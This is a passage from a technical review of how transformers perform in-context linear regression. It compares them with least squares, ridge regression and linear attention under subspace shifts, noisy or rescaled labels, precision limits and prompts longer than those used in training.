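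$$\left(1 + \tfrac{10}{29}\right)\frac{(1-t)^2}{t^2 + (1-t)^2},$$

which is 0.016 at $t = 0.9$, 0.13 at $t = 0.75$ and 0.67 at $t = 0.5$. Ordinary least squares has no error at any of these values.

The transformer's error did not match the control's. If it had, the model could still have learned least squares and failed only because some of the input information did not reach the algorithm. The mismatch rules out the specific version of this explanation that the control tested.

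A difference from the control doesn't show whether the transformer uses the unseen directions. It might ignore them and apply a different rule to the rest of the input, or the unseen components might disturb its computation. Ridge regression on the projected inputs, for example, ignores the unseen directions but would also differ from the control, and with a suitable $\lambda$ it would do better because it allows for the noise. The case $t = 0$ is more informative because the inputs then lie entirely in the unseen directions. A model that ignored those directions would in effect receive zero at every example and at the query, so its prediction could not change with the query. Varying the query within the orthogonal subspace while keeping the examples fixed would test this directly.

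### Weights that training leaves free

For one layer of linear attention, failure in unseen directions follows from the training loss. The layer studied by Zhang and colleagues predicts $\hat y = x_q^\top A\,b$, where $b$ is the average of the products $y_i x_i$. Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the training subspace. Every training input satisfies $x = \Pi x$, so $b = \Pi b$ as well, and

$$\hat y = x_q^\top\,(\Pi A \Pi)\,b.$$

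The loss depends only on $\Pi A \Pi$. In a basis aligned with the two subspaces, this is a 10 × 10 block of the 20 × 20 matrix $A$. The other 300 entries do not affect any training prediction.

Suppose, for example, that inputs are two-dimensional and every training input lies on the first axis. Training then determines only the top-left entry of $A$. Now take a test prompt with inputs $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ and true weights $w = (1,1)$. The labels are $1$ and $-1$, so $b = (0,1)$. For the query $(0,1)$, the right answer is $1$, but the layer's prediction is the bottom-right entry of $A$, which training did not determine.

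Gradient descent does not correct the free entries either, because their gradient is zero. The free entries of $U$ keep their starting values, but $A$ is the product $uU^\top$, so the shared number $u$ rescales them as it adapts to the training subspace. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, would pull them towards zero.

The next table compares three layers that make identical predictions on every training prompt. It gives their relative errors on long prompts without noise.

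| Entries of A outside the trained block | Training subspace | Orthogonal subspace | Whole space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those of the identity matrix | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All zero | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Random, standard deviation 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 4.25 |

A layer with the identity matrix takes a plain gradient step in every direction and generalizes perfectly, but the training loss does not favor it over the other two. A linear attention layer's failure in the orthogonal subspace is therefore expected, and gives no information about the rule it applies inside the training subspace.

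Much of this also applies to the full transformer, which first embeds each 20-dimensional input by multiplying it by a learned matrix. Each label is also represented as a 20-dimensional vector, with its value in the first slot and zeros in the other 19. If labels pass through the same matrix as the inputs, as in Garg and colleagues' set-up, they add one direction to the ten that the inputs cover. The loss does not depend on how the matrix acts on the remaining nine.

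The optimizer could still change the embedding in those nine directions. Hill and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight and can therefore push the weights in directions that the gradient does not contain. But nothing in training would make these changes improve predictions on unseen inputs. Their weight decay was also too weak to erase the leftover weights. At the stronger of their two settings, 500,000 steps shrink a weight by about 0.005%. For the first 30,000 steps, a curriculum set some coordinates of the inputs to zero. If this happened after the projection, it would have moved the inputs partly out of the training subspace and given the model slight exposure to the orthogonal subspace.

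An arbitrary embedding alone would not stop exact least squares from working. Suppose the later layers work with ten numbers $Kx$ computed from each input, where $K$ is an arbitrary matrix on the orthogonal subspace. If $K$ is invertible there, least squares makes the same predictions from $Kx$ as from $x$, because the fitted weights absorb the inverse of $K$. The failure in the orthogonal subspace is therefore evidence that the model does not run exact least squares on every input distribution. It is weaker evidence against the model running exact least squares only on evenly spread inputs, because $K$ can make the spread very uneven. If $K$ is a random 10 × 10 matrix, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance of $Kx$ is typically about 2,000 times the smallest, and Garg and colleagues' model already lost accuracy at a ratio of 400.

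### When training covers the whole space

Garg and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained a model on inputs from all 20 dimensions and restricted only the test inputs to a random 10-dimensional subspace. The model's error was 0.036 after 10 examples, 0.0014 after 20 and 0.00057 after 40. The error at 40 examples is as low as on ordinary prompts, and the error at 20 is much lower than the usual 0.02 because the model has only ten unknowns to determine.

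This shifts the covariance. If the inputs keep their usual average length, the variance doubles in ten directions and falls to zero in the other ten. A single layer of linear attention trained on long prompts from the whole space would overestimate the relevant half of $w$ by a factor of 2, for a relative error of 1. The examples also become linearly dependent at the eleventh, which almost never happens before the twenty-first on ordinary prompts. Garg and colleagues take the low error between 10 and 20 examples as a sign that the model has learned a valid way to separate the new information in an input from what earlier inputs already supplied.

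The training curriculum probably doesn't explain this success. It passed through 10-dimensional inputs on the way to 20, but those inputs always used the same coordinates, whereas the test subspaces were random. A model trained without the curriculum also showed no qualitative difference on most shifted prompts.

Hill and colleagues suggest that Garg and colleagues' model generalized because the shift occurred within the prompt, between the examples and the query. That explanation fits the test with examples from one orthant but not the subspace test, where examples and query come from the same subspace and both differ from training. Coverage explains the subspace results better. Every direction in the test prompts had appeared in training, so training had constrained all the weights those prompts use.

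### Weight vectors confined to a subspace

Hill and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which the training inputs covered the whole space and the weight vectors $w$ stayed in a 10-dimensional subspace. The results looked nearly the same, with a large error when $w$ came from the orthogonal subspace. But the cause must be different, because the inputs now cover every direction and the loss constrains the transformer's weights for all of them.

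Training favors predictions consistent with a $w$ in the subspace. When Hill and colleagues used subspaces of 5 and 15 dimensions, the error on prompts like those in training levelled off after about 5 and 15 examples respectively. Least squares doesn't restrict $w$ to the subspace, so it needs 20 examples. With a 10-dimensional subspace, the relative error of least squares is still 0.5 after 10 examples. The restriction therefore makes the transformer more accurate in training but also makes it fail when $w$ lies outside the subspace.

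*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that when one layer of linear attention is trained on weight vectors from a single subspace, its test error depends on the angle $\theta$ between that subspace and the one used in testing. In the limit of long prompts without noise, the layer projects the test weight vector $w$ onto the training subspace, so the relative error is $\sin^2\theta$, which is 0.25 at 30 degrees and 1 at 90 degrees. Training on several subspaces can remove this dependence.

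### The accuracy gap on familiar prompts

Hill and colleagues conclude that transformers do not emulate least squares even on their training distribution. They found that the two have similar errors when there are fewer examples than dimensions, but once examples outnumber dimensions, the error of least squares is lower by several orders of magnitude. Training the transformer for two or three times as long made no appreciable difference.

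The ratio overstates the transformer's failure because, without noise, least squares has zero error apart from rounding, so the error of any approximate method is orders of magnitude larger. This was true even of ridge regression in the same experiment, although its formula is almost the same. The gap rules out that the transformer implements least squares exactly, but not that it does so approximately.

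*Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, by Liu, Grogan and colleagues, points to a more basic limit, the precision of the transformer's arithmetic. The mean squared error of their transformers levelled off at about $10^{-5}$, nine orders of magnitude above that of gradient descent, even when the examples fully determined the answer. The transformers also struggled to learn the simple task of multiplying numbers entry by entry. Every algorithm in the comparison depends on products such as $y_i x_i$, so imprecise multiplication would limit the accuracy of all of them.

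The construction by Bai and colleagues shows that transformers can do better in principle. But *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* treats expressing a precise algorithm and learning it from data as separate obstacles. In the easier, one-variable case studied in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, training did find a closed-form solution, but the training target was the least squares estimate itself.

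### The spectral signature

Hill and colleagues also looked for a sign of the failure inside the model. For each prompt, they collected the vectors at the input positions just before the readout, the final step that turns each vector into a prediction. They stacked these vectors into a matrix and computed its singular vectors, the directions along which the vectors vary most.

On prompts from the training subspace, two directions accounted for most of the variation, and they were almost identical across prompts. Hill and colleagues call this pattern a spectral signature. On prompts from the orthogonal subspace or the whole space, the variation was spread over more directions, and the main ones changed between prompts.

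A test based on this pattern measured how closely each prompt's top two directions matched reference directions computed from 20 pooled prompts. A two-dimensional normal distribution was fitted to the resulting pairs of scores, and the test counted how many new prompts fell inside the region that should contain 95% of familiar ones.

| Model's training inputs | Prompts from the training subspace | Prompts from the orthogonal subspace |
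|---|---|---|
| 10-dimensional subspace | 94% | 19% |
| Whole space | 91% | 93% |

In both rows, "training subspace" means the subspace used to train the restricted model. The 94% mostly confirms that the fit was sound, since the region was built to contain about 95% of familiar prompts. The 19% is the more informative result, although its standard deviation over 20 repetitions was 12 percentage points. The model trained on the whole space treats both kinds of prompt alike, as expected from its training.

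The two directions determine most of the prediction. In the restricted model, they account for 98.5% of the length of the final representations, and removing everything else changes the predictions by a mean squared difference of 0.195, about 2% of the labels' variance of 10. This is still large compared with the error of an accurate model. For the model trained on the whole space, the difference is 0.09, about seven times the squared error that Garg and colleagues' model reached with 40 examples, although some of this difference may come from positions early in the prompt.

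The readout vector also lines up with the signature. On familiar prompts, about 90% of its squared length lies along the top two directions of the prompt's representations and less than 1% along the next eight. On prompts from the orthogonal subspace, the shares are 35% and 39%. The readout is fixed after training, so the change must come from the representations, whose main directions of variation are now less aligned with the readout.

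Hill and colleagues found that prompts with a weaker signature had larger errors, but they calculated this correlation over prompts from both subspaces together. The two groups differ in both signature and error, so a correlation would appear even if the signature did not predict error within either group. A correlation among orthogonal prompts alone would be stronger evidence that the signature tracks the size of the error.

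The signature can help detect unfamiliar prompts, but it does not explain why the model fails on them. The unstable representations and the wrong predictions both come from earlier layers, and Hill and colleagues do not establish how attention, normalization and MLPs produce the pattern. The signature also does not identify which algorithm the model uses. Any accurate model that predicts a single number by projecting its last-layer representation onto a fixed vector must have representations that vary along that vector, whether the earlier layers run least squares, gradient descent or something else.

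Hill and colleagues found a similar pattern outside regression in a preliminary experiment with the language model Qwen3-4B. They asked it to decode words in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 43% of words with a shift of 13, which is common in online text, and 10% with the rarer shift of 4. The main directions in its representations were also less stable for the rarer shift. Because the model failed far more often on that shift, the comparison cannot separate the effect of unfamiliar prompts from that of failed decoding.

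## Noisy and rescaled labels

The tests so far changed the inputs and kept every label exact. Errors on noisy labels are harder to interpret because least squares makes them too, and its errors are very large near one prompt length. A transformer's error therefore means little unless it is compared with the error of least squares on the same prompts.

### How noise affects least squares

Suppose each label is $y_i = w \cdot x_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ has variance $\sigma^2$, and measure the squared difference between the prediction and the noise-free answer $w \cdot x_q$. For standard normal inputs and $n$ examples, with $n > d + 1$, least squares has an expected squared error of

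$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n - d - 1}.$$

With $d = 20$ and $\sigma = 1$, the expected squared error of least squares is 20 at $n = 22$ and 1.05 at $n = 40$. The average squared answer is also 20, so with 22 noisy examples least squares does no better than always predicting zero.

The damage comes from directions in which the inputs hardly vary. Along an eigenvector of $S$ with eigenvalue $\mu$, least squares divides the matching component of $b$ by $\mu$, which leaves noise of variance $\sigma^2/(n\mu)$ in the estimated weight. When $n$ is close to $d$, a random prompt nearly always has a direction with a tiny $\mu$. The expected error is infinite at 19, 20 and 21 examples. With fewer examples, least squares picks the shortest weight vector that fits the examples exactly, which keeps the weights moderate. At $n = 10$, noise adds only 1.1 to the error of 10 that comes from having too few examples.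 As $n$ grows, the error falls, rises to a peak near $n = d$ and falls again, a pattern statisticians call double descent.

Ridge regression divides by $\mu + \lambda$ instead of $\mu$. For standard normal weights, the best penalty is $\lambda = \sigma^2/n$, and the expected squared error in each weight is then $\lambda/(\mu + \lambda)$. This never exceeds 1, so the peak disappears.

A single layer of linear attention has no peak either, because it doesn't invert anything computed from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues give its error for noisy labels. If the layer was trained on long prompts with standard normal inputs, noise adds $\sigma^2 d/M$ to the error, which is 0.5 at $M = 40$. If it was trained on prompts of 40 examples, noise adds only 0.2, because the stored matrix is smaller. But the layer already has an error of 6.9 on those prompts without noise.

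The next table gives expected squared errors for $d = 20$ and $\sigma = 1$. The ridge regression values are approximate. The linear attention layer was trained on clean prompts of 40 examples. Dividing each error by 20 gives the relative error.

| Examples | Least squares | Ridge regression, best λ | Linear attention, clean labels | Linear attention, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.1 | 10.9 | 20.4 | 21.3 |
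| 20 | infinite | 4.2 | 11.4 | 11.8 |
| 22 | 20 | 3.4 | 10.6 | 11.0 |
| 30 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| 40 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 6.9 | 7.1 |

With 22 examples and noisy labels, the linear attention layer has about half the error of least squares, although it is much worse on clean labels. A model with a large error on noisy labels may therefore still be more accurate than least squares, but that doesn't make it a better regression method in general.

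### Transformers trained without noise

Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on clean labels only, then tested it on labels with added noise of variance 1. Its error closely followed that of least squares except near 20 examples, and it had the same kind of peak. Model size mattered little. With 40 examples, a 6-layer model with 1.2 million parameters was almost as good as the 12-layer one and close to least squares.

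Suppose a method computes its weight vector as $Gy$, where the matrix $G$ depends only on the inputs. To recover every possible $w$ from clean labels, $G$ must satisfy $GX = I$. With 20 examples in 20 dimensions, the only such matrix is $X^{-1}$, which least squares uses. Any method of this form that is exact on clean labels must therefore have the same peak as least squares on noisy ones. The transformer's relative error on clean labels was 0.02 at 20 examples, so a peak of some height was to be expected.

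The peak is evidence against a short run of plain gradient descent. With 20 examples, the largest step size that is stable on typical prompts is about 0.5. Twelve steps of that size multiply a component of $b$ by at most 6, while least squares multiplies it by $1/\mu$, which can be in the hundreds. With gradient descent, noise would therefore add at most about 2.6 to the squared error, which is too little to produce a clear peak.

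The results at 40 examples are more informative, because many matrices now satisfy $GX = I$. For example, a method that fits the first 30 examples and ignores the last ten would be exact on clean labels, but its error on noisy labels would be 2.2, compared with 1.05 for least squares. By the Gauss–Markov theorem, least squares has the smallest noise error of all methods that satisfy $GX = I$. A model that is nearly exact on clean labels and close to least squares on noisy ones must therefore combine the examples in roughly the way least squares does, at least if its predictions are close to linear in the labels. Clean prompts alone cannot show this. But Newton's iteration converges to the same fit, so the result doesn't identify which algorithm the model uses.

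Ridge regression would have done better than least squares on these prompts, but Garg and colleagues point out that a model trained on clean labels cannot be expected to learn it.

### Transformers trained with noise

Hill and colleagues tested the opposite change by training a transformer on noisy labels, with inputs from the whole space, and testing it on clean labels. Its error was similar to ridge regression's, and higher than that of least squares or a transformer trained on clean labels. This agrees with Akyürek and colleagues' earlier claim that transformers can learn to implement ridge regression.

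Hill and colleagues see this as further evidence that the learned mechanism depends on the training distribution. They are right, but a model that learned the best rule for its training data would behave the same way. With 40 examples and training noise of variance 1, ridge regression matched to that noise has a squared error about 0.1 lower than least squares on noisy labels and about 0.09 higher on clean ones. It trades accuracy on clean labels for accuracy on noisy ones, and the loss on clean labels corresponds to a relative error of only 0.004. The result is therefore good evidence that transformers don't learn one fixed regression algorithm whatever their training data, but weak evidence that they learn a poor one.

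A more flexible method could do well on both kinds of prompt. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, a model could estimate $\sigma^2$ from the residuals of the least squares fit and choose $\lambda$ accordingly. Training at a single noise level doesn't reward this extra computation.

Demir and Doğan set the weights of their simplified softmax layer for 50-dimensional inputs and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, then kept them fixed while varying the test noise. When prompts had as many examples as dimensions, the layer fell further behind the best ridge regression as the noise grew. Longer prompts reduced the effect. They report that choosing the best attention temperature closes the gap.

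Their own formula suggests that this works only when the noise is strong. If the inputs and the regression weights keep their training variance of 1, the best temperature for $M$ examples is about

$$\tau = 1 + \frac{d + \sigma^2}{M},$$

and the relative error at this temperature is $1 - 1/\tau$. With $M = d = 50$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the temperature is 2 and the relative error is 0.5, while the best ridge regression has an error of about 0.01. At $\sigma^2 = 50$, where the noise is as large as the signal, the errors are 0.67 and 0.62.

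Most of the temperature correction on short prompts is $1 + d/M$, which shrinks the predictions to allow for the prompt length and does not depend on noise. In this example, raising $\sigma$ from 0 to 1 changes the best temperature only from 2 to 2.02. A linear attention layer trained on prompts of that length would already have this shrinkage in its stored matrix, but Demir and Doğan's formula for the weights leaves it out.

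Another experiment varied the share of wrong labels in the science questions given to Llama2-7B, using wrong answers related to the right ones. The best temperature rose with the share of wrong labels, as it does with noise in the regression formula. This supports the theory only loosely, because a wrong multiple-choice answer is quite different from a small random error in a number.

### Rescaled labels

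Rescaling clean labels is a clearer test than adding noise because it doesn't change how hard the problem is. If $w$ becomes $cw$, least squares and fixed-step gradient descent from zero keep the same relative error. So if a transformer's relative error changes, neither method exactly describes what it computes.

This argument holds only if the labels are noiseless. If $w$ triples while the noise stays fixed, the ratio of noise variance to signal variance falls by a factor of nine, and so does the best ridge regression penalty.

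The trained linear attention layer passes the test, in theory and in von Oswald and colleagues' experiment with scaled weight vectors, but full transformers do not quite pass. Garg and colleagues multiplied the weight vector by four factors and measured the error with 40 examples. As with their rescaled inputs, the relative error depends on whether they divided by $d$ throughout or adjusted the divisor to the new scale.

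| Factor c | Reported error | Relative error if the divisor was always d |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.011 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.0032 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.0031 |

If Garg and colleagues adjusted the divisor, the reported errors are already relative errors, and the worst case is a 46-fold rise when the labels triple. If they didn't, the worst case is an 18-fold rise when the labels shrink to a third. Either way, the relative error changes with $c$, so the model's predictions are not exactly proportional to the labels. They are close to proportional, since the relative error never exceeds 0.03, and Garg and colleagues reasonably call the model relatively robust to this change. Layer normalization may explain part of the departure from proportionality, because it changes the balance between a label and its position vector, as it does for rescaled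 inputs.

In practice, one can avoid the problem by dividing the labels by their root mean square before putting them in the prompt, then multiplying the prediction by the same number. The relative error then cannot depend on $c$. This improves the predictions but does not change the algorithm the network has learned, because the scaling happens outside the network.

### A twelve-layer model on much larger labels

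*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports a much larger failure. Its 12-layer transformer trained on prompts with 20 examples in 5 dimensions. The inputs were adjusted so that the singular values of $X$, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$, had a largest value of 5 and a smallest value of 1. A single step size therefore works for gradient descent on every prompt. The test changed only the size of the weight vector, and with it the size of the labels. (The paper writes "inputs" for what are labels here.)

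When the labels became ten times as large, the transformer's mean squared error rose by a factor of $10^8$. The larger labels alone account for a factor of 100, so its relative error rose about a million-fold. With a fixed number of gradient descent steps, the mean squared error stayed at about the same order of magnitude.

How bad the predictions became depends on how accurate they were in training. After a million-fold rise, a relative error of $10^{-8}$ would still be only 0.01, while one of $10^{-6}$ would reach 1, no better than predicting zero. The relative error of Naim and colleagues' model rose only about 30,000-fold when its coefficients grew tenfold, but its predictions became nearly useless. The million-fold rise is still strong evidence against gradient descent and least squares, whose relative error should not have changed.

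### The limit on precision

The same study, *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, also found that accuracy was limited on prompts like those in training. The experiments used models with up to 64 layers, trained on problems of the same size. At first, each added layer reduced the error more than a step of gradient descent would, which matches the fast convergence that Fu and colleagues observed. The gains then faded, and 64 layers were hardly better than 32. The best mean squared error was about $10^{-8}$, while gradient descent reached around $10^{-14}$, the limit of 32-bit arithmetic.

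To find the cause, the study trained transformers on three simple operations that gradient descent needs. Two-layer models learned to copy values between positions and to apply a linear map, both with errors of about $10^{-8}$ or less. The models were less accurate at multiplication, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Even eight-layer models only reached an error of $10^{-6}$, and more heads or wider layers helped little.

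A proof in the paper shows that one softmax attention head cannot square its input exactly for all inputs. Intuitively, this is because softmax attention outputs a weighted average of values that are linear in the input. If the input grows tenfold, this average can grow at most about tenfold, but the square grows a hundredfold. A network can approximate multiplication well over the range of numbers it saw in training and still be far off outside it. The limit on precision and the failure on larger labels could therefore have the same cause, although the experiments don't establish this.

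The theorem covers only one attention layer, and a deep transformer with MLPs can approximate multiplication much more closely. The theorem also allows attention to be linear in the labels. If the scores depend only on the inputs and the values only on the labels, the outputs scale in proportion to the labels. A trained transformer's sensitivity to label size therefore depends on its learned weights and other components as well as the softmax.

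### Networks built from multiplications

The proposed alternative replaces softmax attention with operations that multiply exactly. Its main example is BaseConv, which combines entry-by-entry multiplication with convolutions (weighted sums along the prompt). With weights set by hand, BaseConv can run gradient descent with an error of about $10^{-13}$. Ordinary training on regression prompts only reduced the error to $10^{-5}$, so a suitable architecture was not enough for training to find a precise algorithm.

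*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* gets around this by training the network to output the result of one gradient step, which is easier than learning to solve the whole regression problem. Random variation between training batches was the main remaining obstacle, so the training method averages updates over time and adjusts the learning rate according to how well the gradients of different batches agree. Three-layer networks, one with BaseConv and one with linear attention, learned a single step almost to the limit of 32-bit arithmetic. Running the trained step repeatedly gave an error of about $10^{-13}$. Networks that learned four steps at once reached $10^{-10}$.

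On unfamiliar labels, the repeated BaseConv step had a generalization error 10,000 times smaller than the transformer's. This shows that a trained network can be far less sensitive to label size, but the two networks had different training tasks. The transformer had to learn a method from examples of correct answers, whereas BaseConv was trained on examples of gradient steps and then run in a loop. BaseConv's robustness is therefore little evidence of which algorithm a network would learn from correct answers alone.

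The learned step should also become unstable on larger inputs, as gradient descent does. With singular values between 1 and 5 and a summed squared error loss, the step size that converges fastest in the worst direction is $2/26$, and the largest stable one is $2/25$. A network that had learned the $2/26$ step would start to diverge once the inputs were 2% larger, even if it multiplied exactly.

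## Prompts longer than those seen in training

Without noise, least squares has zero error once a prompt contains $d$ linearly independent examples, so a model that had learned it would do no worse with more examples. Trained transformers often fall short of this in two ways. A single layer of linear attention applies a correction that suits only the training length $N$, so its error stops falling before it reaches zero. A full transformer can lose accuracy abruptly as soon as the number of examples in the test prompt, $M$, exceeds $N$.

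### A correction for the training length

The matrix $\Gamma^{-1}$ in the trained linear attention layer shrinks its predictions to allow for random variation in short training prompts. Longer test prompts vary less, but the shrinkage stays the same. For $\Lambda = I$, the error formula of Zhang and colleagues reduces to

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{1}{\left(1 + \frac{d+1}{N}\right)^2}\left[\frac{d+1}{M} + \left(\frac{d+1}{N}\right)^2\right].$$

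The first term in the brackets comes from random variation in the test prompt and falls as $1/M$. The second comes from the fixed shrinkage and falls as $1/N^2$. It does not contain $M$, so a longer test prompt does not reduce it.

When $d = 20$ and $N = 40$, $\Gamma = 1.525\,I$. As the number of examples in the test prompt grows, $b$ approaches $w$, so the layer's prediction approaches $1/1.525$, or about 0.66, of the right answer. The missing 34% gives a relative squared error of $0.34^2$, or about 12%, which adding more examples does not remove.

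The next table shows how the error approaches this floor. It also shows a layer with the same weights that always divides its sum by 40 instead of by $M$, and a layer trained separately for each test length.

| Test examples M | Trained at N = 40, divides by M | Trained at N = 40, always divides by 40 | Trained at N = M | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
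| 100 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.14 | 33 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Unlimited | 0.12 | Unlimited | 0 | 0 |

At 100 examples, the fixed shrinkage accounts for more than half of the layer's error. Retraining at that length would help only a little, because a layer that shrinks less is more sensitive to random variation in the prompt. At 400 examples, retraining would cut the error by almost two thirds. This is consistent with a theorem by Wu and colleagues, which guarantees good performance from a similar layer only at prompt lengths close to the training length.

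When $\Lambda = I$, multiplying every prediction by 1.525 removes the floor. This cancels the shrinkage, and the relative error becomes $21/M$, which goes to zero as $M$ grows. But it also raises the error at 40 examples from 0.34 to 0.53. The best constant depends on the prompt length, and training yields the one that is best for $N$ examples.

Training prompts would need about 190 examples to lower the floor to 1%. Training on a mixture of shorter lengths raises the floor. If the loss covered every prefix from 1 to 40 examples, as it does for GPT-2-type models, the best constant would fall from 0.66 to 0.31, because the shortest prefixes need the most shrinkage, and the floor would rise to 48%.

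Zhang and colleagues also give a simpler upper bound on the error. Its $1/N^2$ term grows with the condition number of $\Lambda$, and they take this to suggest that uneven inputs lead to larger errors. Under the exact formula, uneven inputs don't always increase the error. Suppose half of the 20 directions have variance 1.9 and the other half 0.1, keeping the total variance at 20. The bound on the floor rises from 0.28 to 4.8, but the floor itself falls from 0.12 to 0.08. The layer estimates the low-variance directions very poorly, but queries are small along them, so the average error hardly changes.

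*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* proves for linear attention that lengthening the test prompt can only reduce the error, if the test data otherwise come from the pretraining distribution. The error of linear attention that divides by $M$ therefore has a floor but does not spike as the test prompt grows. Lengthening the training prompts, however, can either raise or lower the error.

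### Why the layer has to divide by the prompt length

The error decreases only if the layer divides by $M$. A layer that keeps dividing by the training length responds to extra examples as it would to larger inputs. In the table, its error rises above 1 at about 101 examples.

A softmax layer avoids this problem because its attention weights always add up to one. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained single softmax layers with several heads from random starting weights. With two heads, one learned positive weights and the other negative ones. Their scores are small multiples $\pm c\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$, and when $c$ is small, the difference between the two heads' averages of the labels is approximately

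$$\frac{2c}{M}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i - \bar x)\cdot x_q,$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean of the example inputs. This is one gradient step with the mean removed from the inputs, and the factor $1/M$ comes from the softmax itself.

He and colleagues report that the softmax layer generalizes to longer prompts, while linear attention generalizes poorly without a normalization that depends on prompt length. The softmax layer's advantage is limited to this normalization. The constant that multiplies its output is also fixed after training, and the best value for short training prompts is too small for very long ones, so the formula above implies an error floor for this layer too.

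### The spike in GPT-2-type models

The failure in full transformers looks quite different. In the GPT-2-type models that Zhang and colleagues trained, error spiked when the test prompt became longer than the training prompts. The spike appeared for all three training lengths (40, 70 and 100 examples), whether the training and test covariances were each fixed or random.

The spike moves with the training length $N$, and the labels here had no noise. It is therefore not the peak that least squares has on noisy labels, which would stay near 20 examples.

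Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the cause is GPT-2's position encodings. Attention on its own doesn't distinguish the order of its inputs, so GPT-2 adds a learned vector to the item at each position. These vectors start at random values, and training updates the one for a given position only when a prompt is long enough to reach it. Inputs and labels occupy separate positions, so a prompt with 40 examples and a query fills 81 positions. Each example beyond the training length adds two positions whose vectors still have their random starting values.

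The spike became smaller when the test inputs had higher variance, which Zhang and colleagues could not explain. Two explanations are possible, though nobody has tested either. Larger inputs may leave an untrained position vector with less influence after layer normalization. The models were also already less accurate on those prompts, which would make a spike less visible.

Some researchers may have used position encodings unintentionally. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* that both Garg and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues built on a GPT-2 module from the Hugging Face library. The module adds position encodings by default, even if the code that calls it doesn't specify them.

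### Removing the position encodings

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, trained 12-layer models with and without position encodings on prompts of up to 40 examples in 20 dimensions. In one task the weight vectors were standard normal, and in the other only three of the 20 weights were nonzero. With position encodings, performance dropped sharply on prompts with more than 40 examples. Removing the encodings made the models much more accurate on these longer prompts in both tasks and hardly changed their accuracy on prompts of up to 40 examples.

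GPT-2 can match each label with the input before it even without position encodings, because its causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The first label has one input before it, the second has two, and so on, and the network can get some information about position from these differences. Panwar and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the same effect in language models to the mask.

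In regression, the order of the examples does not matter as long as each input stays with its label. Panwar and colleagues tested whether their model was sensitive to order by shuffling the examples in 20 different ways at each prompt length. The model's error barely changed.

Transformers trained on other tasks behave similarly. On a set of reasoning-like tasks, *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) finds that GPT-style models without position encodings generalize to longer inputs better than models with any of the explicit encodings it tests. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), which trains transformers to simulate simple state machines, also identifies unseen positions as a major cause of failure on longer sequences. As a remedy, it keeps the encodings but adds a random number between 0 and 400 to all the positions in a training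 batch, so that the network trains on high position numbers without needing long sequences.

### Failing to read the prompt and failing to regress

A model can fail on a long prompt in two ways. It may misread the prompt, for example by not matching the 41st label with the 41st input, so that even a perfect regression rule would be applied to the wrong data. Or it may read every pair correctly but apply a rule that predicts poorly for that number of examples.

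The error floor in linear attention comes from its learned prediction rule, which contains a constant fitted to the training prompt length. On longer prompts, this constant makes the predictions too small. The floor can't come from mispairing inputs with labels or from mishandling position encodings, because each column of the prompt matrix already holds an input with its label and the layer has no position encodings.

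The spike in full transformers is harder to classify. A longer prompt contains both positions and a number of examples that the model did not see in training, and either could cause the error. Panwar and colleagues' result suggests that the positions are the cause, but a model trained without positional encodings might also have learned a different regression rule that works better with more examples.

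Liu and colleagues used random offsets to separate the effect of more examples from the effect of unfamiliar position numbers. They trained models on prompts with at most 44 examples and tested them with up to 100. The models had to predict both the label and its uncertainty, and the amount of label noise varied between prompts. One model had no position encodings and another had GPT-2's built-in ones. Two more were trained with a random offset added to each prompt's position numbers, up to 22 for one and up to 100 for the other. These two saw higher position numbers during training, but never more than 44 examples in a prompt.

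The model with built-in encodings got much worse beyond 44 examples. The offset models did much better at any position whose number had occurred in training, even when the prompt was longer than any training prompt. The model without encodings also stayed close to the best possible predictor. This is good evidence that the main problem was reading the prompt, because the offsets should not have helped if the regression rule broke down above 44 examples.

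The experiment has two weaknesses as an explanation of Zhang and colleagues' spike. First, Liu and colleagues plot the error in the predicted uncertainty, not in the predicted label. The two errors are related, because a model must read a prompt's examples to estimate its noise well, but they need not rise together. Second, the offset models encode a position as a single number, while GPT-2 has a separate learned vector for each position. An unseen position is therefore an unusually large number in the offset models and an untrained vector in GPT-2. A more direct test would take one trained GPT-2-type model with a spike, keep the examples fixed and change only the position vectors.

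The spike is weak evidence of which regression algorithm a model has learned. A model could run nearly exact least squares on the pairs it extracts and still have a spike if it extracts the later pairs incorrectly. A user can avoid the problem by leaving out enough examples to keep the prompt within the lengths seen in training. On clean data in 20 dimensions, this loses very little accuracy, since the model of Garg and colleagues already had a relative error of 0.0006 with 40 examples.

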